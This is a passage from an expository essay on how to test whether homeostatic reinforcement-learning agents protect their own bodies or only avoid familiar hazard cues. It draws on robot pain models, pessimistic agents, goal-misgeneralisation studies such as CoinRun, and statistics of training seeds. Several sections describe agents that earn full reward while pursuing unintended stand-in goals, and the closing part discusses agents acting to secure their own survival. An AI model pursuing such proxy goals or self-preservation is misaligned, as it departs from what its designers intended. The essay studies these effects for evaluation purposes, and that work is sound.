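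An agent that minimises surprise and cannot die may find a place without any randomness and stop looking for new experiences, which *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes as the "dark room problem". An animal that did this would starve, unless its growing hunger was surprising enough to drive it out. A surprise penalty can even discourage escape from danger, as Han and colleagues suspected it did in their predator arena.

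### When the body departs from prediction

Prediction errors can tell an agent more about its own safety if the predictions concern its own body. A robot with a body model predicts what its sensors should report after each movement and compares this with the actual readings:

$$E=\sum_i\left(s_i-\hat s_i\right)^2$$

Here $s_i$ is a reading and $\hat s_i$ is its predicted value. If $E$ passes a threshold, the robot registers a fault. This can reveal damage from a cause the robot has never encountered. For example, acid that weakens a joint will change how the arm moves.

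*Neural Associative Skill Memories for safer robotics and modelling human sensorimotor repertoires* (Mahajan, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of such a model on a simulated robot arm. A network learned two ways of picking up and placing an object, from ten demonstrations of each. In 980 trials, one of the arm's seven joints then missed its target angle and jammed. The network detected 82–83% of these faults, with a threshold that also flagged 1–5% of normal readings. It identified the right joint in 79.5% of cases, compared with 41% for a simpler method that used only the average and spread of past readings. But the largest error isn't always at the faulty joint. When the second joint jammed and drove the gripper into the floor, the fifth joint was among those with larger errors.

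In another simulation, a falling cube knocked the arm off course, and its controller brought it back to the predicted path. This response is self-protective if the path is still safe. But if the arm had hit a hot pipe that wasn't there before, the same correction would push it back against the pipe.

Feng and Zeng (2022), in *A brain-inspired robot pain model based on a spiking neural network*, used a real robot, the small humanoid Nao. The robot first moved its straight left arm at random and learned where its hand should appear in its camera image. When someone then bent the elbow with a black object, the hand was no longer where the robot had predicted. The robot entered a state the researchers call "robot pain" and said "OUCH!" It learned to associate the black object with this state, and later moved away when it saw the object coming.

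To avoid damaging the robot, Feng and Zeng treated its bent elbow as an injury and had it ignore its elbow sensor. The experiment illustrates the difference between surprise and harm well, because the robot reacted to a harmless change in its posture as if it were a fracture. The researchers also programmed the avoidance movement themselves. The robot learned only to connect "pain" with an object it had already met, so its later avoidance of the object was not a response to a hazard it had never met.

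$E$ also does not depend on whether a change is good or bad. A joint that is 10 degrees from its predicted angle adds 100 to $E$ whether the joint is broken or someone is lifting the arm out of a fire. A homeostatic agent's drive would differ between the two cases if the agent monitored tissue damage.

Robots can also protect themselves without predicting anything. In *Design and Human Evaluation of Tactile Withdrawal Reflexes* (2026), a skin-covered robot arm converts pressure into a "pain gain" that controls how it withdraws. The arm then returns to its previous position and continues its task. Such a reflex responds to unfamiliar objects as readily as to familiar ones, but only once they touch the skin.

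### When caution is the best policy

If one unfamiliar object in a hundred is deadly and nothing reveals which, an agent that tries a hundred has a 37% chance of surviving, while one that refuses them all will survive if it has enough familiar food. Refusing may be the best policy for staying alive, even though it doesn't depend on recognising any particular threat.

The theoretical case for such caution goes further. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, wrote that they knew of no general-purpose method for avoiding new kinds of failure. They propose an idealised agent that considers many possible models of the world. It keeps the most probable ones until they cover, say, 95% of its belief, and chooses the policy $\pi$ with the best worst case among them:

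$$\pi^{*}=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu\in\mathcal M}\ V_\nu^{\pi}$$

where $\mathcal M$ is the set of models it has kept and $V_\nu^\pi$ is the value of the policy if model $\nu$ is true. For instance, the agent might give a 70% chance to a model in which a fruit is worth 0.8 and a 30% chance to one in which it is worth 0.1, while leaving the fruit is worth 0.5 in both. On average the fruit is worth 0.59, so an ordinary agent eats it. The pessimistic agent needs both models to reach 95%, so it plans for 0.1 and leaves the fruit alone.

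Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will never be the first to cause an event from a chosen class, with a probability as close to 1 as the designer likes. This guarantee covers disasters that the designers never thought to describe. But it doesn't distinguish good events from bad ones, so it may also rule out the first taste of a safe new fruit. The agent therefore has a mentor who can sometimes act in its place. If the mentor eats the fruit, eating it is no longer unprecedented. In the long run the agent does at least as well as its mentor and almost never has to ask for help. The exact method needs far too much computation to run, and Cohen and Hutter mention earlier experiments in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

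Some animals also learn from others what not to fear. *A large-scale study across the avian clade identifies ecological drivers of neophobia* notes that house sparrows can learn from other sparrows to be less wary, and that rooks overcome their fear of new things in groups. Wariness protects a bird from possible risks, but can also keep it from using new food and nesting sites.

*Food Neophobia in Wild Rats (Rattus norvegicus) Inhabiting a Changeable Environment* describes how a rat investigates new food on its own. The rat at first avoids the food, then takes a small sample and moves away. It eats more if it doesn't become ill, but develops an aversion to the food if it falls ill within several hours.

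Drive reduction gives an agent a good reason to do the same. In the example with the new food and the poison, a full portion offers a possible gain of 0.21 and a possible loss of 0.09. With a tenth of a portion, the gain is $0.5^2-0.47^2=0.029$ and the loss is $0.03^2=0.0009$. The possible gain is about 32 times the possible loss, compared with just over twice for the full portion, because slight damage to a healthy body barely raises a squared drive. Tasting works only if a small dose does little harm and the agent can connect the harm with the food. An agent with frozen weights would need memory to use the result.

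Inborn fears also protect animals from dangers they have never met. Inherited caution can therefore be part of a survival disposition, and so can a learned reluctance to try new things. Neither proves that an agent has such a disposition, because an agent could refuse every unfamiliar object without predicting what any of them would do to its body, so a test needs the equally strange but harmless pool described earlier.

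Survival times alone can't distinguish general caution from a survival disposition. In another of Maass's simulations, a rover that worked at full effort lasted 120 months. One that limited its effort from the first day, without sensing any damage, lasted about 301 months, and one that sensed its damage and responded to it lasted about 316. Restraint worked almost as well as sensing damage because the rover's wear followed predictably from its workload. A simulated care robot that lifted patients lasted about 168 months with the same restraint, but 323 months when it sensed its own wear and chose gentler work.

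## Which tests separate a survival disposition from values tied to familiar hazards?

A homeostatic agent that avoids a hazard may be responding to the threat to its viability (a survival disposition), to sights that accompanied damage in training (cue-bound values) or to unfamiliarity itself (novelty caution). An agent that avoids every fire in its training field could have any of these tendencies, or a mixture, so a tester needs situations in which they lead to different behaviour.

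### Why training behaviour can't decide

An agent can earn full reward in training while pursuing a goal its designer never intended. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) studied agents that keep their skills in a new setting but use them to pursue a stand-in for the rewarded goal, which they call goal misgeneralisation. Their best-known example uses CoinRun, the platform game described earlier. The reward was correct, but the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level in training, so agents could earn full reward by running there. When the researchers moved the coin to random places after training, the agents still got past enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

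The same ambiguity arises in a field where fire is the only hazard, because an agent that only avoids orange glow gets as much reward as one that protects its body.

A stand-in can also be a step towards the reward. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, agents needed keys to open chests, and only opening a chest brought a reward. The agents trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with the ratio reversed, they went out of their way to collect keys they had no use for. A homeostatic agent that always ran to a pond after a burn might likewise come to value ponds, and run to one even when the new danger is drowning.

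Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (*CoinRun*, 2023) repeated the coin experiment and found that a standard agent got the coin in 59.1% of the new levels, but a simple program that kept moving right and sometimes jumped got it in 55.5%. They think the agent's small advantage may come from being better at dodging monsters and lava. A test with hazards needs a similar baseline, because an agent will avoid some hazards by luck. The tester can get one by measuring how often the agent's usual route would cross the hazard's location if nothing visible were there.

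Armstrong and colleagues' own method raised the figure to 71.7%. The agent explored some of the new levels without reward, the method produced two goals that fitted the agent's training, and a person chose between them. The agent then trained further in the new levels, so the test did not use frozen weights.

More varied training can also help. Langosco and colleagues found that agents pursued the coin much more reliably when just 2% of the training levels had it in a random place. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why rare exceptions may not be enough. Suppose that the total reward in each level lies between 0 and 1, and that a share $\alpha$ of the training levels separates the true goal from the stand-in. An agent that pursues the stand-in everywhere loses nothing in the other levels and at most 1 in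 these, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$. If training only gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible score, and

$$\alpha\le\varepsilon$$

it can end with an agent that pursues the stand-in. For example, if one training episode in a thousand contains a harmless glow, an agent that flees every glow loses at most 0.001.

In experiments with three kinds of maze, standard training kept producing the wrong goal until the share of levels that separated the two goals reached about 10% in two kinds of maze and about 1% in the third. Methods that favour levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score usually needed fewer such levels, though they sometimes failed too. A designer could therefore make an agent's values less tied to glow by adding harmless lamps to its training. But lamps would then be familiar, so the tester would need to test with something else.

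### Four objects

Comparing how an agent responds to four objects can separate the three explanations. One is a fire of the kind the agent met in training. Another is a lamp with the same orange glow but no heat. The other two are grey rocks of the same shape, one hot enough to burn and one cold. The agent has never met a lamp or a rock. It can reach food beyond each object by a short path across the object or a longer path round it. The paths divide close enough to the object for the agent to feel any heat before it chooses. *EVAAA* has agents with suitable temperature sensors, and its code is public.

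The table gives the share of trials in which the agent takes the longer path. The figures are invented to illustrate the pattern.

| Explanation | Fire | Lamp | Hot rock | Cold rock |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Survival disposition | 95% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| Cue-bound values, tied to glow | 95% | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Novelty caution, plus a learned avoidance of glow | 95% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Testing the agent with the fire only confirms that it still does what it learned. Of the three explanations, only a survival disposition makes the agent avoid the hot rock much more than the cold one. Cue-bound values make it avoid the lamp more than the cold rock, and novelty caution makes it avoid even the cold rock. A real agent may show some of each. If it avoids the lamp in 60% of trials, the hot rock in 70%, the cold rock in 40% and a familiar harmless bush in 10%, no single explanation accounts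 for all four rates.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness (2024)* suggests a way to compare the explanations, because it measures how directed an agent is at a goal by how well the hypothesis that it is pursuing that goal predicts its behaviour. Suppose an agent meets each object once and avoids only the fire and the hot rock. Based on the figures in the table, the probability of this result is $0.95\times0.9\times0.9\times0.9\approx0.69$ under a survival disposition and about 0.0086, or 81 times less, under each of the other explanations.

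This calculation depends on the predictions in the table, which are least reliable for heat. If fire was the only hot thing in training, the agent may have learned a low value for hot air as well as for glow. It would then avoid the hot rock because of a familiar cue. The tester can check this by using a rock that is warm but doesn't burn and varying the agent's body temperature. Suppose stepping onto the rock raises body temperature by 0.3, and the drive is the squared deviation from the set point. An agent that is 0.4 too cold gains $0.4^2-0.1^2=0.15$ by stepping on, while one that is 0.4 too hot loses $0.7^2-0.4^2=0.33$. An agent that protects its body should use the rock when it is cold and avoid it when it is hot. An agent with a fixed low value for heat would avoid the rock in both cases. The agent should have learned to regulate its temperature in some other way, such as by moving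 between sun and shade, so that the rock presents a new problem.

Colour can also mislead the tester. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave them a choice between a yellow gem and a line of another colour. Most agents preferred the gem to a red line, but many preferred a green line to the gem. They traced these choices largely to how the agents received colour. A yellow object appears in both the red and green channels of a digital image, and different agents had learned to rely on different channels. An orange fire is brightest in the red channel, where a pale grey rock can be just as bright. An agent that detects fire by its brightness in the red channel might avoid such rocks and seem cautious about novelty. Testing the agent with rocks of several colours would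 reveal the mistake.

The hot rock may also be stranger than the cold one, since it changes the air as well as what the agent sees. An agent that is wary of novelty might then avoid it more. To make the comparison fair, the tester could give the cold rock an unfamiliar but harmless smell. If the agent has a world model, the tester can check that both rocks cause similar prediction errors.

Some hazards give no warning before contact, so no agent can choose well between the rocks before touching them. The tester can then use the retest described earlier, offering both rocks again once the agent has touched each and recovered from any slight damage. An agent with a survival disposition and a working memory should now avoid only the rock that hurt it. Novelty caution should weaken toward both rocks, or at least toward the harmless one, because they are no longer new. An agent with cue-bound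 values and frozen weights should behave as it did before.

An agent can pass this version because it learned in training to avoid whatever has just hurt it. That would be real but limited self-protection, since it works only for dangers the agent has already felt and survived.

### When fire stops burning

Psychologists use a related test to distinguish goal-directed behaviour from habit. They train an animal to perform an action for food, then make the food unattractive, for example by pairing it with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes the animal ill. According to *Predictive representations (2024)*, an animal under goal-directed control should stop the action because its result is no longer worth having, while an animal acting from habit should continue because nothing has devalued the action itself. *Navigation through the complex world (2023)* notes that animals with extensive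 training often do continue. The result can therefore depend on how long an agent has trained, so a tester should try copies saved at several stages of training.

The tester can make fire harmless, place the agent in one fire and see whether it still avoids others. An agent with frozen weights needs memory to adapt. If the agent keeps learning by the temporal-difference rule, its old values may still last a long time. For example, if fire has a value of −0.08 and the learning rate is 0.5, one harmless contact with a reward of 0 changes the value to −0.04, and a second changes it to −0.02. The value approaches 0 but never rises above it, so an agent that can walk round the fire without losing anything has no reason to stop doing so. The tester could give it a reason by putting food on the far side.

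Continued avoidance can also be sensible. If 500 fires have burned an agent and one has not, the chance that the next will burn it is $501/503$, or 99.6%, assuming that each fire is an independent draw and that all burn rates were equally likely beforehand. The tester should therefore give the agent some evidence that the change will last. For example, if the agent knows from training that glass blocks heat, the tester could put the fires behind glass. An agent that then takes the short path past the fire has used information about its own safety. One that still avoids the fire could have cue-bound values or could be wary of an unfamiliar arrangement.

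Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) developed a demanding version of such a test in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*. An agent first learns to reach two targets, one worth 4 and one worth 2. The researchers then cut the value of the better target to 1 and let the agent train only in a small zone around it. They then test the agent from starting points all over the environment. If it can combine the new information with what it already knows, it should head for the target worth 2, even from places it has not visited since the change.

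PlaNet and DreamerV2, two methods that learn a world model from images, both failed to adapt. The researchers examined DreamerV2's reward predictions to find out why. When it kept its old experiences, it still overestimated the reward at the target where the reward had been reduced. When the researchers cleared those experiences, it predicted that reward correctly but forgot the rewards elsewhere. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes (2023)* later got DreamerV2 to adapt by discarding old experiences only from the part of the environment that had changed.

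The scores alone would have been misleading. In a simpler grid, a model-free agent kept going to the target whose reward had been reduced, yet it collected more reward than two of the three model-based agents. Those two had changed their behaviour, but mostly moved back and forth without reaching either target. In a hazard test, an agent that stops avoiding fire once it becomes harmless, but then wanders about, could score worse than one that keeps avoiding it. The tester should record the agent's route as well as its total reward.

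### Food at rising risk

If an agent protects its body as a whole, the risk it accepts should depend on its condition. A tester can check this by placing food behind a steam jet, a hazard the agent has never met. The jet fires at random, and the agent can watch it and feel its heat from a safe distance before deciding whether to go for the food. The tester raises the chance of a burn from trial to trial.

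Suppose the food restores 0.2 units of energy and a burn removes 0.3 units of tissue integrity. The drive is the sum of the squared deviations. The table gives the highest chance of a burn at which fetching the food still lowers the expected drive. The calculation ignores healing and any other later effects.

| Energy deficit | Undamaged body | Integrity already down by 0.3 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.2 | 44% | 15% |
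| 0.4 | any risk | 44% |

For the mildly hungry agent, the meal is worth $0.2^2=0.04$. A burn subtracts 0.09 if the agent's body is undamaged, so the limit on the chance of a burn is $0.04/0.09$, or 44%. If the agent is already injured, a burn subtracts 0.27 and the limit falls to 15%. For the hungrier agent, the same meal is worth 0.12, so with an undamaged body it would gain from eating even if a burn were certain.

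A survival disposition should produce limits that change in roughly this way, though an agent that plans further ahead would also consider healing and the chance of dying. Novelty caution should make the agent avoid a steam jet that fires rarely about as much as one that fires often, if both are equally unfamiliar. An agent with values tied to fire might ignore the steam.

Mahajan and Seymour note that animals, too, may knowingly accept danger when the alternative is bad for them, for example when they fight for resources. They also describe research in which hunger or thirst suppressed an animal's sustained pain, so that the need for food could take priority over tending an injury.

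### Changing and reading internal signals

The tester can also clamp an interoceptive reading, holding it at a fixed value whatever is happening in the body. An agent that weighs danger by its own condition should become more careful near the hot rock if the tester clamps its tissue integrity reading at 0.7 while it is unharmed. An agent that has only attached a fixed low value to glow wouldn't change its response to the rock.

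Clamping the agent's reading at 1.0 is useful only after contact. Before any damage, the reading is already near 1.0, so the clamp changes almost nothing. After a burn, the clamp keeps the reading from dropping, so if the agent still withdraws, it must be responding to something else, such as heat or the sight of the rock.

An agent may also behave strangely under a clamp because the clamped reading no longer responds to its actions. For comparison, the tester can clamp a reading that shouldn't affect the choice, such as hydration. If that disrupts the agent just as much, the result shows little about how the agent protects its tissue.

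In *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent*, the forager kept its survival advantage when its world model broke down and when the locations of things changed, because its estimate of its bodily state updated separately from that model. The agent that spread its attention evenly couldn't cope with either problem. A body signal can therefore help in changed surroundings. But the designers specified by hand how that signal directed attention, and the tests didn't include a hazard the agent hadn't met in training.

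The tester can more directly examine what the network predicts before the agent touches anything, by showing it pairs of scenes that differ only in whether the rock is hot. The agent's current drive is the same in both scenes, so under drive reduction any difference in value reflects a difference in predicted average future drive. If the value estimate is 0.02 lower beside the hot rock, the network predicts an average drive 0.02 higher. A world model that includes the body can give clearer evidence, because the tester can use it to predict tissue integrity after a step onto each rock.

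Langosco and colleagues read out the value network of their CoinRun agent in this way, using 950 images. Its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. But the value network and the policy had learned different stand-ins for the coin. The value network gave its highest values to places beside the end wall, while the policy always tried to move right. When the researchers let the agent pass through the wall, it did so all 114 times it got there. A low value for the hot rock would therefore be evidence that the network had learned something about danger, but not that the agent would act on it.

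The read-out is most useful when compared with the agent's behaviour. If the model predicts damage and the agent walks round the rock, a survival disposition becomes more likely. If the model predicts damage but the agent doesn't avoid the rock, the agent may value the food more than avoiding damage, or its policy may not use the prediction. If the agent avoids the rock although the model predicts no damage, caution about new objects or a response to a familiar cue is a better explanation.

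### Inability or indifference?

An agent that walks onto the hot rock may not have felt the heat, or may be bad at following the longer path. To rule out these explanations, the tester needs a control task that requires the same perception and movement but involves no danger. For example, a chilled agent could stand at the same fork, with gentle warmth coming from the longer path. To warm up, it has to notice the difference in temperature and take that path.

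Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, provide a way to use such a control. They compare an agent's performance $R$ with the performance $R_c$ that its measured abilities would allow and the performance $R_0$ of random choice:

$$\frac{R-R_0}{R_c-R_0}$$

The result is 1 if the agent makes full use of its abilities and 0 if it does no better than chance. Suppose random choice leads to the longer path half the time, and the agent takes it in 90% of control trials but only 60% of trials with the hot rock. Its score is

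$$\frac{0.60-0.50}{0.90-0.50}=0.25$$

so it was able to avoid the rock far more often than it did. If it had also managed only 60% in the control, its score would be 1, and poor perception or movement could explain its failures.

Everitt and colleagues used the measure on eight language models that had to build towers from blocks. They tested the component skills separately, and most models fell short of what those skills allowed, often because they didn't measure the blocks enough times. For a homeostatic agent, the control covers sensing heat and taking the longer path, but not working out that heat will damage the body. A low score could therefore come from a failure to make that inference. A read-out of the world model might reveal such a failure.

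Perception can also distort the choice between two objects. Ramanauskas and Şimşek noticed that shrinking the image of their original maze made the lines invisible about half the time, but the gems only about 20% of the time. An agent could seem to prefer gems because it saw them more often, so they redesigned the objects to remove the difference. They also measured skill separately from preference by counting the steps an agent took to reach either object. A trained agent took 4 steps on average, and a random agent took 96.

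If an agent can't do the original task, its failure in the changed one means little. Wan and colleagues therefore judge whether a method can adapt only if it does nearly as well as possible before the change. A hazard test could similarly exclude agents that can't reliably find food or avoid familiar fire, provided the tester reports how many were excluded.

### Scoring the results

Testing one agent on the hot rock thousands of times gives evidence about that agent alone. To learn what a training method usually produces, the tester has to train many agents from scratch, each with a different random seed (the number that sets an agent's starting weights and the random events of its training). Each training run then counts as one observation.

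Suppose a tester trains 20 agents and tests each one in 1,000 episodes. Ten always avoid the hot rock and ten never do, so the average avoidance rate is 50%. The 95% margin of error is about 0.7 percentage points if all 20,000 episodes are treated as independent, but about 22 points if the 20 agents are treated as the sample. The average also doesn't show that the same training produced two kinds of agent.

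Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained more than 1,000 agents and found that changing only the random seed could change which object an agent preferred, even when the agent remained good at the task. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. If a particular unusual preference appears in one training run in 500, a study with 20 runs has a 96% chance of missing it.

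The number of runs needed depends on the question. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning (2023)* advises that five are almost always too few for strong claims and that even 30 can be too few if the results are heavily skewed. In *CRAX*, a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) found that their confidence intervals narrowed quickly up to five runs and slowly after that, and chose ten. But a narrow interval can still miss the true value. *Position (2024)* measured how often this happened in comparisons of algorithms across many environments. When every environment was weighted equally, the intervals contained the true value as often as they should only with more than 100 runs of each algorithm in each environment.

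A count of deaths makes the uncertainty easy to see. Suppose none of 20 independently trained agents dies in its one encounter with a new hazard. If the true death rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{20}$. Setting it to 5% gives

$$p=1-0.05^{1/20}\approx0.14$$

so the data are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a death rate of about 14%. Getting the limit below 1% would take 299 runs without a death. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning (2026)* uses a slightly more cautious interval for a similar yes-or-no result. When none of its 50 training runs succeeds, the interval still extends to 7.1%.

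The same paper reduces noise by training the variants from the same 50 seeds and comparing them pair by pair. It also averages each agent's score over its last few test points, because some agents' scores changed considerably from one point to the next. Tests of hazard avoidance could use both methods, for example when comparing homeostatic reward with a fixed penalty.

Average survival time can understate differences in safety because most tests stop at a time limit. In Yoshida's foraging task, the best agents reached the limit of 2,000 steps, so we know only that they could live at least that long. If one agent has a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying at each step and another has a 1 in 20,000 chance, they would live for 2,000 and 20,000 steps on average without a limit. With a limit of 2,000 steps, the averages are about 1,260 and 1,900, so the second agent appears to live only about 50% longer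 even though its risk of dying at each step is ten times lower. Better measures are the share of agents still alive at each step, or the number of deaths divided by the total number of steps lived.

Removing unfinished runs would make this worse. Everitt and colleagues excluded runs in which a model didn't complete its building task within a reasonable number of steps. In a survival test, excluding unfinished runs would remove the agents that survived, because they are the ones still running at the end.

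### When a list of hazards is long enough

A sceptic might object that these tests look for a difference that doesn't exist. If an agent's value function gives low values to fire, acid, predators, steam and everything else that could kill it, perhaps it simply has a survival disposition. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) make a more general argument of this kind in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. In their example, a mouse running toward cheese may have the goal of eating that particular piece, eating any cheese or staving off hunger, and its behaviour fits all three descriptions. They argue that looking inside the agent doesn't settle which goal it has either, because researchers still have to decide which goals to look for and how finely to divide them. They conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively.

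An actual agent trains on a limited set of hazards, so the two explanations imply different failures. If its safety comes from values that cover many hazards, it should do worse as new hazards become less like those in training. If it has a survival disposition, it should do worse as evidence of harm becomes harder to perceive, even when the hazard looks familiar. The objection is right about an agent whose values cover everything it could ever meet, since no test of its behaviour would separate the two descriptions. For most purposes, the choice between them wouldn't matter in that case.

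To distinguish a survival disposition from wide coverage of hazards in training, a tester could train one group of agents with three kinds of hazard, another with ten and another with thirty. All the agents would then face the same new hazards, some similar to the training hazards and some not, each with and without a perceptible sign of harm. For example, a stream that dissolves crates looks nothing like fire but gives clear evidence of danger. If only agents trained with something similar avoid the stream, wide coverage explains the result better. A survival disposition is the better explanation if agents from all the groups avoid it when they see the crates dissolve, and not otherwise.

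Changing the agent's body would also distinguish a survival disposition from values tied to familiar hazards. Suppose an agent has learned to avoid ten hazards that all do damage through heat. The tester gives it a heatproof shell and lets it discover at one hazard that heat no longer harms it. If the agent had learned a separate low value for each hazard, it would still avoid the other nine. If it avoids them because it expects heat to damage its body, that one experience should change its response to all ten. The tester can also make water corrode the agent's body. After slight damage from a puddle, an agent that understood the change would avoid rivers too, although it had always crossed them safely.

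A test can use a threat that never touches the agent. Suppose a gate is closing between an agent and its only source of water, and the agent can keep it open by pushing a stone into the gap. The gate has never hurt the agent, and the agent isn't thirsty yet. If it pushes the stone without having learned to do so in training, it would be acting against a future threat to its viability. But the danger has to come soon enough to matter under the agent's reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, thirst 200 steps away still counts for 13% of its full weight. With 0.9, it counts for less than a millionth of one percent, so even an agent that predicted its own death from thirst would have almost no reason to keep the gate open.
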